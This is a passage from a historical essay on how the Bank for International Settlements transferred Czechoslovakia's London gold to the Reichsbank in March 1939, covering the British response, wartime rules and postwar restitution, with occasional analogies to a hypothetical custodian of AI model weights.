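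Another explanation is appeasement, the policy of meeting Hitler's demands in the hope of avoiding war. The British press offered it at once. The *Financial News* called its leading article of 27 May "Financial Appeasement", and the *Daily Herald* complained that Norman was continuing the policy after even the Prime Minister claimed to have given it up. Beyen agreed in his memoir, blaming the "appeasing governments of those days". In a 2005 article that Wrenn discusses at length, the historian David Blaazer concluded that the affair was an act of appeasement by the Bank of England, which decided the question for much the same reasons that had shaped the wider policy.

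Wrenn objects that Norman would not have needed to keep information from his own government if he had been carrying out its policy. This is a fair objection to the simple explanation that London gave the gold away on purpose. Roufos offers some evidence for that explanation, a telegram sent to the US Treasury in early June 1939. According to the telegram, the British government had assured a German delegation in London that nobody would object to the BIS turning the gold over to the Reichsbank. But the report is second-hand, and it is unclear when the Germans received the assurances. If they received them in May, Britain would only have been accepting what had already happened.

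Appeasement also explains the decisions made in London better than those made at the BIS in Basel. Beyen, the bank's president, was Dutch, worked in Switzerland and had no instructions from the British government. Appeasement probably influenced him indirectly. After watching Munich and its aftermath, and hearing nothing back when he asked for help, he could reasonably have concluded that no government would support him if he defied Berlin.

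Duty has the most direct evidence. Beyen said in 1939, and again ten years later, that he had been obliged to comply, and the speed of the transfer is consistent with a bank treating the order as routine. But duty does not explain why he looked for someone to overrule him, or why nobody did. Explaining that requires Norman's doctrine and the political climate after Munich. The German investments probably made the bank more comfortable complying, but nobody can say how much without a document connecting them to the decision.

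### How good is the defence?

Beyen had a better case than his critics allow. A central bank leaves gold with a foreign custodian because it expects to get the gold back without explaining itself. If the custodian can decide that a customer's government is illegitimate, or that its officers are not really free, every customer has to worry about what the custodian thinks of its politics, and weak countries have to worry most.

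Beyen also seems to have had no competing order from any other Czechoslovak authority. President Emil Hácha had signed a declaration placing his country's fate in Hitler's hands, under massive pressure from Hitler and his ministers. If Beyen had refused the National Bank's order, it is unclear for whom he would have been holding the gold or who could ever have released it. He would have been making foreign policy without a mandate, at a time when the great powers had no policy he could follow.

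This is a good argument against letting a bank's president confiscate a customer's gold on suspicion, but a much weaker one against pausing the transfer. A delay until the next Board meeting would have left Prague's ownership untouched and passed the political question to the people who controlled the bank. It would not have hurt the customer either, since only the Reichsbank needed the gold quickly. When the BIS pressed the Bank of England over another transaction in June, it could at least point to payments due the next day. Prague had no such deadline in March, because on paper it was only moving its gold from one custodian to another.

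If Beyen had paused the transfer, Funk would have protested, and the Board might have approved it anyway. Beyen would also have had to improvise, since none of the provisions that he and his critics cite covered what to do when an army occupied a customer's capital city. A rule that automatically suspended such orders would have let him tell Berlin that the decision was not his.

The defence is weakest for the two days after the transfer. Even if Beyen had to move the gold from Prague's account to the Reichsbank's, the Reichsbank, as the owner of earmarked gold, then had a right only to its bars in London. The BIS had no obligation to find it gold in Amsterdam and Brussels instead.

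The BIS nevertheless arranged swaps for the Reichsbank. Without them, the Reichsbank would have had to ship the bars across the Channel, which would have shown up in the export figures, sell them in London, or find Dutch and Belgian partners itself. Any of these would probably have taken longer, and the French governor was already asking questions. The BIS even seems to have added 40 bars from its own stock, which no order from Prague required it to do.

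## Why did the British and French governments not stop the transfer?

On 16 March 1939, two days before the date on Prague's order, the MP George Strauss asked the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Simon, to keep Czechoslovakia's gold in London out of German hands. Simon replied that nobody had yet requested any of it. According to Hansard, he added that the government had asked the Bank of England to consult it before making any "exceptional transfers" of Czechoslovak gold or balances.

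Five days later the Bank of England moved £5.6 million of gold out of a BIS account that its staff believed was Prague's, and nobody there told Simon. He heard on 24 March, according to Hansard for 27 June. The news reached him indirectly, he thought from the Continent, and probably came from the French government. The Bank also learned on 24 March of a French message about the transfer and of the British reply, according to Hansard for 29 June.

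Even if the government had banned transfers the next day, it could have kept at most about 5.9 tonnes of the gold, about a quarter of the total, because the Reichsbank had already swapped the rest.

The French government had even fewer options. The gold had never been in France, the BIS was in Switzerland, and no French bank was handling the order, so the government could only press others to act. Fournier had already tried that with Norman on 22 March.

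The governments failed to stop the transfer partly because they learned of it too late. But Simon told MPs in May that he could not have intervened anyway, because Britain had promised by treaty not to interfere with the BIS's assets.

### What the treaties forbade

In the Hague agreements of January 1930, the founding governments promised that the BIS's property and the deposits entrusted to it would be safe in their territory from seizure, confiscation, bans on exporting gold and similar restrictions, in peace and in war. The Brussels Protocol of 1936, which Britain ratified the next year, made clear that this covered property that the BIS's customers owned and another institution held in the BIS's name. The gold in account No. 2 was property of this kind. According to the Bank of England's history, seventeen governments had bound themselves in this way, including those of Britain and France.

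Brown explains that the founders wanted to take politics out of reparations and loan payments. All of the BIS's gold lay within reach of some government, and the bank would have been useless for this purpose if one creditor country could seize the funds in a quarrel with another.

This protection was designed for threats from the country where the gold was held. Prague's gold was in a friendly country, and the threat came from a government that had taken control of the owner. The immunity did not protect against that, and it prevented the one government that could have intervened from doing so. If a custodian of AI weights had the same immunity, its host government could not seize the weights, but it also could not block a release that someone had forced on a beneficiary.

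On 5 June Simon reported what the Law Officers, the government's legal advisers, had told him. According to Hansard for 5 June, their advice was that:

- the agreements of 1930 and 1936 barred the government from stopping the Bank of England, "by way of legislation or otherwise", when the BIS ordered it to transfer gold;
- the law that Parliament had passed in March to block Czechoslovak assets did not prohibit such a transfer, and even if it did, the Treasury would break the treaties by withholding its consent;
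- the Bank of England had no right of its own to refuse the BIS's order;
- the Treasury had no means of getting a court to rule on whether it could hold up a transfer until someone had settled who owned the gold.

The advice about the March law is the hardest to understand. The World Gold Council's *Czecho-Slovakia (Restrictions on Banking Accounts) Act, 1939* (1939) reprints the bill's main clause. The clause covered bank accounts that a Czechoslovak company, or "any person on behalf of" one, had on 15 March. It also forbade anyone who held gold in the United Kingdom on behalf of such a company to part with it. This might seem to include gold that the BIS kept in London for the National Bank. Simon did not explain why it didn't. The Law Officers may have reasoned that the Bank of England held the gold only on behalf of the BIS.

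This did not affect the March transfer, because the bill was not yet law when the gold moved. If the Law Officers were right about the treaties, a better-drafted law would not have helped.

Their advice on what the government could forbid did not settle what it could ask for. Labour's Frederick Pethick-Lawrence wanted an assurance that Norman and Sir Otto Niemeyer, the two Bank of England men on the BIS Board, would not act against British policy in Basel. Simon answered that they did not represent the government or get their authority from it. He also said he was unaware that one of them was the BIS's chairman.

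Harold Macmillan, then a backbencher, twice suggested that Britain use the arbitration clause in the 1930 convention, either against Switzerland for allowing the transfer or through a case between the Bank of England and the BIS. Simon said he knew of no dispute to arbitrate. Arbitration in June could not have brought back gold already in Berlin, but it might have established whether the BIS had to obey an order its customer had given under duress, which nobody had ever ruled on.

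### The gold in Prague's own name

The closest thing to a test of the immunity's effect is a comparison with gold that did not have it. According to *The Bank for International Settlements actually financed Hitler's war machine* (2013), a press article very hostile to the BIS, the Germans forced the National Bank's directors to send two transfer requests, one to the BIS and the other reportedly for gold that the National Bank kept at the Bank of England in its own name. Popular accounts put that gold at about 27 tonnes.

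The figure of 27 tonnes may be right, but the parliamentary record does not confirm it. Hansard for 11 July gives £16 million as the total of blocked Czechoslovak gold and cash. Of this, £6.75 million was unspent money that Britain had given or lent to Czechoslovakia after Munich. The remaining £9.25 million included all the gold and every other balance. At £240 a kilogram, 27 tonnes would have been worth about £6.5 million, which is within that remainder. When Strauss asked how much of the total belonged to the National Bank's reserves, Simon said that the Act gave the Treasury no power to find out.

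The government protected these assets first by request and then by law. Around 16 March it asked the Bank of England to make no unusual transfers, and soon afterwards it asked the other banks to do the same. The bill followed on 21 March, the day the Bank moved the BIS gold. When Simon presented it on the 22nd, he said that it would give legal cover to institutions that had already done as he asked, and that every one of them had complied (Hansard, 22 March). He evidently did not know that the Bank had moved the gold the day before. Pethick-Lawrence supported the bill but called it "absolutely unprecedented", since he did not think a British government had ever taken such action in peacetime. The Commons passed it the next day without amendment.

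The assets stayed in Britain, but the government had its own plans for them. According to the Auckland Star's *Czech Gold* (1939), ministers said in May that they would not release Czechoslovak gold and other assets until someone took on Czechoslovakia's obligations, and that they were holding informal talks with Germany. Germany might therefore have received some of the assets if it had paid the debts. According to Papers Past's *Help Refugees*, Simon planned in July to use the assets to repay the Treasury's £6 million loan, help refugees and settle British claims.

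When the bill was before the Commons, the MP Edmund Harvey said that the government meant to act as trustee for the original owners of the frozen assets, according to Hansard. Britain also had large claims of its own on those assets. During the war, Brown writes, Britain made them available to the Czech and Slovak exiles. On 25 October 1940 the exiles signed some seven million pounds back over to Britain, which was close to bankruptcy, and in return Britain helped pay for their government, army brigade and air force.

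Two other cases, neither involving the BIS, help show what made the difference. The Bank of England gave up the Austrian banks' gold in 1938, as *Time* recalled, and the lists that Michálek cites include Sudetenland gold at the Swiss National Bank.

| Gold | Did the BIS stand between owner and custodian? | Did the host government block it? | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian banks' gold in London, 1938 | No | No | Germany |
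| Sudetenland gold at the Swiss National Bank | No | Not as far as is known | Germany |
| The National Bank's own account in London, 1939 | No | Yes | Stayed in London |
| The National Bank's gold in BIS account No. 2, 1939 | Yes | No | Germany |

Direct custody protected gold only where the host government was willing to block a transfer, and in March 1939 Britain was willing. Holding gold through the BIS took away the government's option to block the transfer, or at least gave it a strong legal reason not to. It also kept the Treasury from learning of the order until it was too late.

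The comparison is limited because Britain had special reasons to freeze the directly held assets. A large part was its own money, and British creditors wanted the rest as security. It might have been slower to act for a country that owed it nothing. The comparison also does not prove that the BIS had to obey the order, since the immunity restrained only governments. It is unclear how Beyen would have responded to a British request for delay, because no British minister made one in time.

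### "A mare's nest"

For two months the public knew nothing about the transfer. Then a newspaper reported that the Treasury had agreed to release the gold. On Friday 19 May the former Prime Minister David Lloyd George repeated the charge in the Commons, pointing at Simon. Chamberlain called the story a "mare's nest", meaning a supposed discovery that turns out to be nothing. The Spectator commented that he had only provoked an angry reaction against himself.

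Simon spent the following weeks defending both the transfer and the Prime Minister's remark. On 23 May he conceded that the Treasury had heard of a German attempt to get the gold and had found no way to prevent it. He argued that Chamberlain had denied only that the Treasury had authorised or assisted the transfer. According to Hansard, Simon said that day that he would have refused permission if the decision had been his. But he defended the Bank of England on principle, warning that London would soon cease to be the world's banking centre if its banks disobeyed their customers' orders.

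Strauss asked whether the BIS had held the gold in trust for the people of Czechoslovakia and had therefore breached that trust. Simon replied that he did not know what the arrangements were between Basel and Prague, and asked why he should. Strauss was probably wrong about the law, because the BIS held the gold as a banker. But his question shows what an outsider expected of an international body that held a small country's reserves.

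The Commons held a full debate on 26 May. Hansard records that at question time that morning an MP proposed warning "our dear friends the Portuguese", Britain's oldest allies, not to deposit any money with the BIS. The same day Simon wrote to Norman to ask whether the Bank of England still had the Czechoslovak gold.

On 30 May Norman replied that the Bank could not tell whose gold it held for the BIS. Simon, the Chancellor, passed this on to the Commons on 5 June as a correction, telling MPs that they had been wrong to suppose the Bank knew who owned the gold. He called the information "completely candid and honourable". If the Bank's own history is right that its staff had been fairly sure whose gold was in account No. 2, the information was neither candid nor honourable. Norman may have thought that a strong suspicion was not knowledge. But Simon had asked a plain question about gold that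 had left the account ten weeks earlier, and Norman let him go back to Parliament without an answer.

Simon was not entirely candid. When Lloyd George asked on 5 June what had become of £6 million of Czechoslovak gold, Simon said he knew nothing about £6 million. On 27 June he told the House that he had received information about a transfer of roughly that sum on 24 March. His earlier answer might have meant that he knew of no such amount still in the vault, but few MPs would have understood it that way.

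On 1 June, between Norman's letter and Simon's statement, the Bank dealt in other Reichsbank gold after consulting Simon but without waiting for the Law Officers' opinion. This was bold at the height of a scandal about this kind of order. The consultation also weakens the Bank's excuse for March, because it shows that the Bank could take a BIS order to the Treasury before acting on it. In March nobody at the Bank had asked, despite the government's request of the 16th.

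The anger continued well into June. The Spectator (1939) reported that the whole House had grown restive at Simon's defence of the two British directors. Pethick-Lawrence asked Simon to think again about consulting them, now that the Reichsbank was completely subordinate to the German government (Hansard for 20 June). This was a good argument, because Simon's position assumed that the BIS's directors were independent bankers, and the German ones clearly no longer were.

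### What changed when war came

On 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, Norman wrote to Sir Richard Hopkins, a senior Treasury official. Hopkins had told him that the government no longer felt bound to respect the BIS's full immunities in wartime. Norman said he would accept the decision, but that it was "quite at variance" with how people had commonly understood the immunities. He pointed out that nobody in the government had ever expressed such doubts in public, and that the Law Officers had upheld the immunities before Parliament only that summer. He added that neutral countries would be surprised, and that hostile propagandists could say Britain kept its agreements only when it suited.

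Hopkins later sent him the government's decision, which the Bank of England's history reproduces. It had six parts:

1. The Bank should not act on a BIS order that seemed likely to benefit the enemy.
2. It should not act on any BIS order without consulting the Treasury.
3. The Treasury would authorise an order only if satisfied that it was unlikely to benefit the enemy.
4. The Treasury would look into an order then pending, to see what the BIS was prepared to say about who owned the assets.
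5. Until that was done, the Bank should treat the order as stopped.
6. Britain would assure neutral countries that it would allow orders on their behalf once it was satisfied about ownership.

In June the Bank's supposed ignorance of who owned the gold had been a reason to let orders through. Under these rules, not knowing the owner was grounds for stopping an order, so the BIS had to disclose its customer to obtain the assets. Norman soon agreed to send the Treasury copies of the Bank's correspondence with the BIS, apart from routine matters.

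I find Norman's objection hard to answer legally. The 1930 promise covered war as well as peace, so the war did not release Britain from it. The government decided that helping Germany was now worse than breaking its word. In March it would have faced the same choice on a smaller scale if it had heard in time, and it had been ready to let the gold go.

Five weeks into the war the French government went further and asked London to instruct Niemeyer, as chairman of the BIS, to prevent the transfer to the Reichsbank of any gold that Prague had left with the BIS and that was believed to be in Amsterdam and Bern. This was very probably the 5.2 tonnes that the BIS had shipped from London to those two cities for Prague on 24 August. The Treasury could have stopped the bars under its own rules if they had stayed in London ten more days, but once they were in Amsterdam and Bern it needed the BIS's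 cooperation.

The Foreign Office was ready to agree and to direct Niemeyer and Norman to protest and ask the BIS's president to refuse any such transfer until he heard further, provided the French directors did the same. Norman thought this was a matter for the Chancellor, Simon, and went to see him on 10 October. A long argument followed, with the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, and Treasury officials in the room. That evening the government sent its offer to Paris. The French welcomed it and asked their own directors to do everything possible to stop further transfers.

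The request was almost the same as Fournier's in March, which Norman had called wrong and dangerous. It also contradicted Simon's statement in June that the British directors took no authority from the government. Yet the public explanation of the March transfer had not changed. Papers Past's *Czecho-Slovakia's Gold*, a report from the same month, still said the Bank of England did not know where the gold had come from.

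### Appeasement, or loyalty to the BIS?

According to Wrenn's summary, Blaazer (2005), in *Finance and the End of Appeasement*, regards the affair as appeasement by the Bank of England. This distinction between the Bank and the government fits the evidence better than Lloyd George's charge. On 16 March the government asked the Bank to be careful, and it then froze £16 million of other Czechoslovak assets. The Bank, however, moved the gold without asking, gave the Chancellor an evasive answer and went ahead on 1 June without the Law Officers.

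But the letter of 4 September counts against appeasement as Norman's motive. Britain was by then at war with Germany and had no reason to appease it, yet he was still defending the BIS's immunities in much the same terms. The simplest explanation is that he cared about the BIS and about agreements between central banks, and would have defended them whichever country gained. In March this looked like appeasement because Germany gained.

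The government's record is also more mixed than Blaazer's division suggests. It blocked the assets in March, but by May it was talking to Germany about them. Still, *In the Shadow of Munich* (Smetana 2008) warns against treating "Munich policy" as an automatic explanation of everything Britain did to Czechoslovakia. Brown, who worked in the British archives, found that officials did not want Germany to have the gold and genuinely believed that they could not block a BIS transfer. He adds that the Czechoslovak government in exile later grudgingly accepted this argument. Its acceptance is only modest support, since the exiles depended on British money and hospitality.

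The Bank of England's history defends the Bank by arguing that no government could have acted without breaking a treaty in peacetime. This is a reasonable defence of Simon, whose position the Law Officers supported. It is a much weaker defence of Norman and his staff, because no treaty prevented them from telling the Treasury on 21 March that the BIS had ordered a large transfer from what they believed to be Prague's account. Simon would then have had two days to telephone Basel and ask for a delay before the swaps began.

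## Did the BIS protect occupied countries better during the war?

By the end of 1939 the BIS had written rules for its conduct in wartime. It consulted the central bank governors on its Board and sent the rules to its members and correspondents on 18 December. It promised to "only carry out operations which are above reproach" in the eyes of both belligerents and neutrals. The BIS reprinted the three rules in its introductory note of 1997. In substance they were:

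1. The bank would not carry out a transaction, directly or indirectly, for the central bank of a country at war on the market or in the currency of that country's enemy.
2. It would not use its own assets in a country at war to make or help a payment to that country's enemy. Nor would it hold gold or other assets there, in its own name, for the enemy's central bank.
3. Before each transaction it would satisfy itself that the first two rules did not forbid it, and would demand statements from the banks it dealt with.

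These rules would not have stopped the transfer of March 1939. Germany and Czechoslovakia were not formally at war, but a declaration of war would have made no difference, because the rules depend on where an asset is held and Prague's gold was in London. The first two rules would have applied only if Germany had been at war with Britain, and that war began more than five months later.

If Prague had sent the same order a year later, the BIS's December rules would have stopped it, because the transfer would have been an operation on the London market for Germany's benefit and would have left the BIS holding earmarked gold in London for the Reichsbank. But by then the British Treasury's wartime rules would probably have stopped it too. The BIS's rules did not apply in neutral countries, where Britain had no such control. Prague's other 5.2 tonnes were by then in Amsterdam and Bern, and the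 rules did not prevent the BIS from moving them to a Reichsbank account there.

The third rule came closest to the safeguard that had been missing in March, because it required the bank to ask questions before it acted. But the questions were about enemy markets, not about whether a customer was acting freely, so an official in Prague with a German commissioner beside him could have answered truthfully without revealing the coercion.

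The rules required the BIS to stay neutral between states at war, which is different from protecting a customer. Neutrality does not determine who may give instructions for a central bank once a foreign army controls its offices. A trustee of AI weights with the same rules would have no guidance if one state coerced another without a war.

The war also removed most of the supervision that Beyen had bypassed. The Board stopped meeting, and directors settled matters such as the annual accounts by correspondence. In January 1940 Thomas McKittrick, the American who had succeeded Beyen as President, offered to ask the directors for written views on questions that would normally have gone to the Board. According to the Bank of England's history, the French and British directors did not approve, and the idea lapsed. Those directors relied instead on an understanding that the BIS would do as little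 new business as possible.

### Dividends

The BIS paid its shareholders a dividend of 6 per cent a year. From the financial year 1940–41 it blocked the dividends due to the central banks of Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia and the three Baltic states, so the occupiers could not collect them.

The BIS treated Bohemia-Moravia and the Netherlands differently from other occupied countries. From 1941 to 1944 it paid their dividends through the Reichsbank, which subtracted the same amount from the monthly interest it owed the BIS. Prague's 4,000 shares earned 150,000 Swiss gold francs a year at the full rate, equivalent to about 44 kg of gold. If the Reichsbank owed the BIS a million francs in interest, it could credit Prague with 150,000 and send the BIS 850,000.

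The BIS lost nothing by this arrangement. Germany gained a little, because it might have had to pay the BIS in Swiss francs or gold but could presumably pay an occupied country in reichsmarks. The central bank in Prague depended for its dividend on the Reichsbank, which had taken its gold.

These sums were tiny compared with the 23 tonnes, but the blocked dividends show that the BIS could withhold a payment from a central bank under German occupation. It is not clear why it did so for Norway and not for the Netherlands. Both countries had governments in exile that might have challenged a payment, so that risk does not by itself explain the difference. The BIS was also able to deal with a central bank in exile, since its list of wartime gold purchases includes 351 kg from "Bank Polski (London)", the exiled Polish central bank.

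### The Baltic gold

The closest wartime parallel to the Czechoslovak order was the Soviet Union's attempt to collect the gold and money that the central banks of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania kept abroad. The Soviet Union occupied the three countries in June 1940 and annexed them that summer.

The BIS evidently did not hand over Latvia's gold, or at least not all of it. Latvijas Banka's *Recovery of Latvia's Gold* (2017) lists the BIS among four institutions from which Latvia recovered 7.7 tonnes between November 1991 and May 1994, after regaining independence. Estonia regained its rights to gold at the BIS when it regained its membership, according to *Eesti Pank*, an encyclopaedia article on the Estonian central bank. Lithuania got back its BIS shares, which it had owned since 1931, according to *31 March in the history of the Bank of Lithuania*, from the bank's Money Museum.

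How the BIS came to keep the gold is much less clear. It may have refused a Soviet-backed order or left one unanswered. The BIS's (1998) guide to its archive lists a file on Baltic gold deposits and claims from 1940 to 1967, which probably contains any order or legal advice. The bank usually destroyed customers' routine papers after ten years, but it kept those of the Baltic central banks and the Reichsbank, presumably because it expected later questions about the gold.

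More is known about what national banks did. *TSRS bandymai perimti Lietuvos banko auksą ir sąskaitas užsienyje 1940–1941 metais* (2005), a Lithuanian article based on state archives, traces how banks abroad answered Moscow's requests for Lithuania's assets:

- The United States, Britain and Switzerland refused to recognise the occupation and rejected the requests.
- Sweden's state bank sent Lithuania's gold to Moscow, though private Swedish banks transferred nothing.
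- Italy, Romania and Hungary, all allied with Germany, transferred the accounts they held.
- Germany accepted the Soviet demands, but its banks said they were waiting for a permit from the currency control office. They were still waiting when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941.

Banks in several occupied countries agreed to transfer accounts but set conditions, such as compensation, and most of Lithuania's accounts never reached Moscow. The most telling example is the German banks, which held the money for nearly a year by citing a missing permit and so never had to decide whether the Soviet request was legitimate. Beyen, by contrast, did not hold Prague's gold even until the next Board meeting.

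The rules of December 1939 do not explain why the BIS kept the Baltic gold. The Soviet Union was not at war with Britain, the United States or Switzerland, so the rules did not forbid a transfer in any of those countries.

The attitude of governments better explains why the BIS refused or ignored the Soviet requests. In March 1939 Beyen had looked for someone to stop him and found nobody. By July 1940 Switzerland, where the bank was based, had openly rejected the requests, and so had Britain and the United States, where it kept much gold. The bank's response therefore matched the position of its host governments.

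The bank also risked little by refusing the Soviet Union, which, unlike Germany, held no BIS shares, had no director on its Board and owed it no interest. The scandal of 1939 must also have made the management more careful. The blocked Norwegian dividend suggests that the bank was willing to resist Berlin as well as Moscow, although blocking a small dividend took much less nerve than refusing the Reichsbank 23 tonnes of gold would have taken.

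The BIS had also helped the Baltic states before the occupation by moving their gold. In the first ten months of the war it gave Latvia 2.3 tonnes and Estonia 1.5 tonnes in location swaps, according to the BIS's note on gold shipments. Four-fifths of the gold it gave all its customers in such swaps in those months was in New York, so much of the Baltic gold probably ended up there. It shipped another tonne to New York for Estonia. Before the war it had sent 1.6 tonnes for Estonia to Stockholm, which turned out to be riskier than New York.

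Britain kept the gold that the Baltic central banks held directly in London from the Soviet Union, but not for the sake of the Baltic states. On 13 August 1940 a minister told the Lords that an Order in Council prohibited transfers of all Baltic assets, including gold (Hansard (1940)). The next day another minister said that the government was considering Soviet objections, according to the press report *The Baltic Gold*. Decades later a Foreign Office minister explained that Britain had frozen the gold to protect its own interests, because the Soviet authorities had seized British property and would not take on the Baltic states' debts (Hansard (1990)).

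In June 1967 Britain sold the gold, 460,220 ounces or about 14.3 tonnes, for £5.8 million (Hansard (1969)). It used the proceeds in a settlement of British and Soviet claims. When the Baltic states became independent again, Britain had to find other gold for them. A treaty text from the British foreign ministry (FCDO (1992)) provides for the transfer of 154,755 ounces, about 4.8 tonnes, to Estonia alone.

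In 1939, the BIS's immunity hurt Czechoslovakia by keeping Britain from blocking the transfer of its gold to the occupier. But the same immunity would have barred Britain from selling gold that the BIS held in London for a Baltic central bank. A host government that can block a bad order can also seize the asset later, and a small state has reason to fear both the bad order and the seizure.

### Gold from Berlin

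The BIS was Germany's creditor as well as its banker. The Reichsbank kept paying interest on the BIS's German investments throughout the war. The BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997) gives the amounts. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand checked them against the BIS's books but did not review currency transactions.

The BIS acquired 9,142 kg of gold from the Reichsbank during the war, including 7,792 kg paid as interest. More than four-fifths of the interest gold came after the beginning of 1943. On 12 April 1945, less than four weeks before Germany surrendered, the Reichsbank set aside the last instalment for the BIS at Konstanz, near the Swiss border. This was 1,526 kg of bars and coins, an advance on interest for the rest of the year, but the Swiss authorities refused to let it into the country.

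According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mystery of Nazi Gold Lingers*, Andrew Crockett, who ran the BIS in 1997, found it strange that Germany had kept up payments arising from First World War reparations while it was at war. The Bank of England's history suggests that the Reichsbank valued the BIS as a place where the two sides could talk as soon as the war ended, and may have thought the interest worth paying to keep the bank going.

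The BIS bought the other 1,350 kg from the Reichsbank in November 1941 and January 1942, and sold it on to the central banks of Romania and Bulgaria.

The BIS also sold 5,480 kg of gold to the Reichsbank, mostly for Swiss francs. The first sale, of about a tonne, took place in Bern on 21 October 1939, eleven days after the British government had agreed to ask the bank's British directors to protest against any transfer of Prague's remaining gold to Germany. The BIS sold the Reichsbank another tonne on 26 October, and in November it sent both to Berlin. The December rules would have allowed these sales, since Switzerland was neutral.

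Germany was not an unusually favoured customer. The Reichsbank accounted for about 9 per cent of the gold that the BIS sold during the war and 13 per cent of what it bought. Wrenn asks whether Germany could have occupied so many countries without crucial financial help from the BIS and the Swiss National Bank. As far as the BIS's gold sales go, this seems exaggerated. The order of March 1939 gave Germany more than four times as much gold as all the BIS's wartime sales to it put together, and Germany did not have to pay foreign currency for it. (A footnote in the BIS's note confirms that Prague's London gold had been earmarked.)

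The more serious problem was where Germany's gold came from. In all, the Reichsbank delivered 13,542 kg to the BIS during the war, for interest and for other payments. After the war the Allied gold commission traced these deliveries through captured records of the Reichsbank and the Prussian Mint. It found that 3,738 kg, more than a quarter, was loot from three central banks:

| Central bank | Looted gold that reached the BIS |
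|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,094 kg |
| Belgium | 1,607 kg |
| Italy | 37 kg |

The mint had melted down much of it and stamped the new bars with pre-war dates, so inspecting the bars would not have shown that the gold was looted. But the BIS knew that Germany had occupied countries with large gold reserves, and it went on taking German gold until the last weeks of the war. As late as 1945, when an American official asked McKittrick about Belgium's looted gold, he maintained that it was still in the Reichsbank's vaults, according to the US government report *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*. The BIS had already received more than a tonne and a half of it. McKittrick may not have known this, but he could not have ruled it out.

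The BIS opened its books to the commission. On 13 May 1948, in Washington, it agreed to give up 3,740 kg of gold, which it delivered on 24 June. It had already passed most of the bars from Germany on to other central banks, so it handed over the 232 bars it still had and made up the remaining 954 kg from its own gold at the Bank of England.

In return, Britain, France and the United States waived all claims against the BIS over looted gold that Germany had transferred to it. They did so on their own behalf and on behalf of the other governments in the reparations agreement and those governments' central banks. The Allies also released the Konstanz gold. The BIS returned less than half of the 7,792 kg of gold it had received as interest.

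The agreement covered only gold that the BIS had received from Germany. The BIS gave up nothing for Czechoslovakia's 23 tonnes, which had gone from the BIS to Germany.

### The resolution to close the bank

The BIS had survived a formal call for its abolition by the time the Allies settled with it. In November 1943 the press reported that Harry White, of the US Treasury, had called the bank German-controlled. According to the Bank of England's history, he added that its American president was "doing business with the Germans while our American boys are fighting Germans". In July 1944 the United Nations conference at Bretton Woods, which designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, recommended liquidating the BIS "at the earliest possible moment".

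According to the BIS website, the reason for the resolution was that the conference saw no useful role for the bank alongside the two new institutions. That is probably only part of the reason. White's remark shows that the bank's dealings with Germany counted against it, and the Bank of England's history traces hostility to the BIS back to the Czechoslovak gold.

The resolution was a recommendation, and the European central bankers who would have had to give up the bank wanted to keep it. Some British officials did too. A month before the conference, a Treasury letter dismissed the idea that Britain had to leave the BIS to avoid being outwitted by the defeated Germans, calling it "the height of intellectual modesty". It added that leaving would hurt the war effort at once. The Chancellor had told the Commons in October 1942 that he had complete confidence in McKittrick.

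The bank also found new work. Its Board began meeting again in December 1946, and in November 1947 France, Italy and the Benelux countries made it the agent for a scheme to offset their debts to one another, which saved them scarce currency. By early 1948, a few months before the BIS returned the looted gold, governments had set aside the resolution to liquidate the bank. Wrenn attributes the rescue to powerful Western interests, some of which wanted a bulwark against communism. Whatever their motives, the BIS was useful again, and closing it would have hurt the countries that relied on it.

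The men involved in the March 1939 transfer did not suffer much either. Beyen left the presidency around when he had been due to retire. Norman remained governor of the Bank of England until 1944, and Roger Auboin remained the BIS's General Manager until 1958.

The BIS faced a threat of abolition that its members did not want to carry out, and then had to return other people's property, but neither gave it much reason to fear failing a customer again. A trustee of AI weights might be even harder to close, because every state that used models through it could lose access at once. If its founders want a penalty that governments would impose, they should choose one that leaves the trustee running, such as compensation paid to the injured state from the trustee's own capital.

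## When did Czechoslovakia get its gold back?

Czechoslovakia got back about 6 tonnes of gold in May 1948 and 18.4 tonnes in early 1982, together a little over half of what it said Germany had taken. Both amounts came from the Tripartite Commission for the Restitution of Monetary Gold, which the United States, Britain and France set up in Brussels in September 1946.

### A pool instead of particular bars

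Allied troops had found gold in salt mines at Merkers in Germany, and the three governments expected to recover more from countries that had received gold from the Reichsbank. Under the Paris reparations agreement of January 1946, all of it went into one pool, which the Commission had to divide in proportion to each country's losses. If countries proved losses totalling 100 tonnes and the pool held 60, each would get 60 per cent of what it had lost, even if its own bars were still intact in the pool.

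A press announcement that Michálek cites gave the reasons. The Germans had melted down much of the gold or destroyed its marks, and some was still missing. It would have been unfair for one country to do better than another because the Germans had not melted its bars.

The pooling rule suited Czechoslovakia, which only had to show that it had lost its gold. Most of its London bars had probably never been in Germany, because the Reichsbank had swapped them for gold in Amsterdam and Brussels, so they were unlikely to be found in a German mine.

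The agreement made an exception for identifiable coins of historic value. Germany had taken coins from Prague, including St Wenceslas ducats worth about a fifth more than their metal. Two Czechoslovak officials identified them in Frankfurt after the war. In April 1948 Czechoslovakia asked for the coins themselves, but the Commission did not respond.

### What Prague had to prove

The Commission accepted claims for gold that had belonged to a country's currency reserves, at home or abroad, when Germany stole it or had it illegally transferred. Losses on or after 12 March 1938, the day German troops entered Austria, were eligible, so Czechoslovakia could also claim the gold it had given up in connection with the Sudetenland. It had to document who had owned the gold, how it had reached Germany and why the transfer was illegal.

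The main items in its claim, which it first submitted on 30 April 1947, were:

| Loss | Pure gold |
|---|---|
| Gold held in London through the BIS | 23,087 kg |
| Gold for the Sudetenland banknotes | about 14,500 kg |
| Coins taken from Prague in June 1940 | 6,376 kg |
| Gold run by the Škoda and Zbrojovka companies | 1,009 kg |

These add up to about 45 tonnes. The Czechoslovak finance ministry later put the total at 45,483 kg. (A Czechoslovak reply of July 1948 dates the Sudetenland transfer to March 1939, which fits the BIS's shipment of some of those bars on the 23rd.)

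Ownership of most of this gold was easy to show because it appeared in the National Bank's accounts. Ownership of the companies' gold was harder to prove. The National Bank had licensed the two firms to manage foreign assets on its behalf, so the bars did not appear in its own books until the summer of 1940, around the time the Reichsbank took them. Czechoslovakia had to produce the licences and an old letter to show that the gold had belonged to the National Bank all along.

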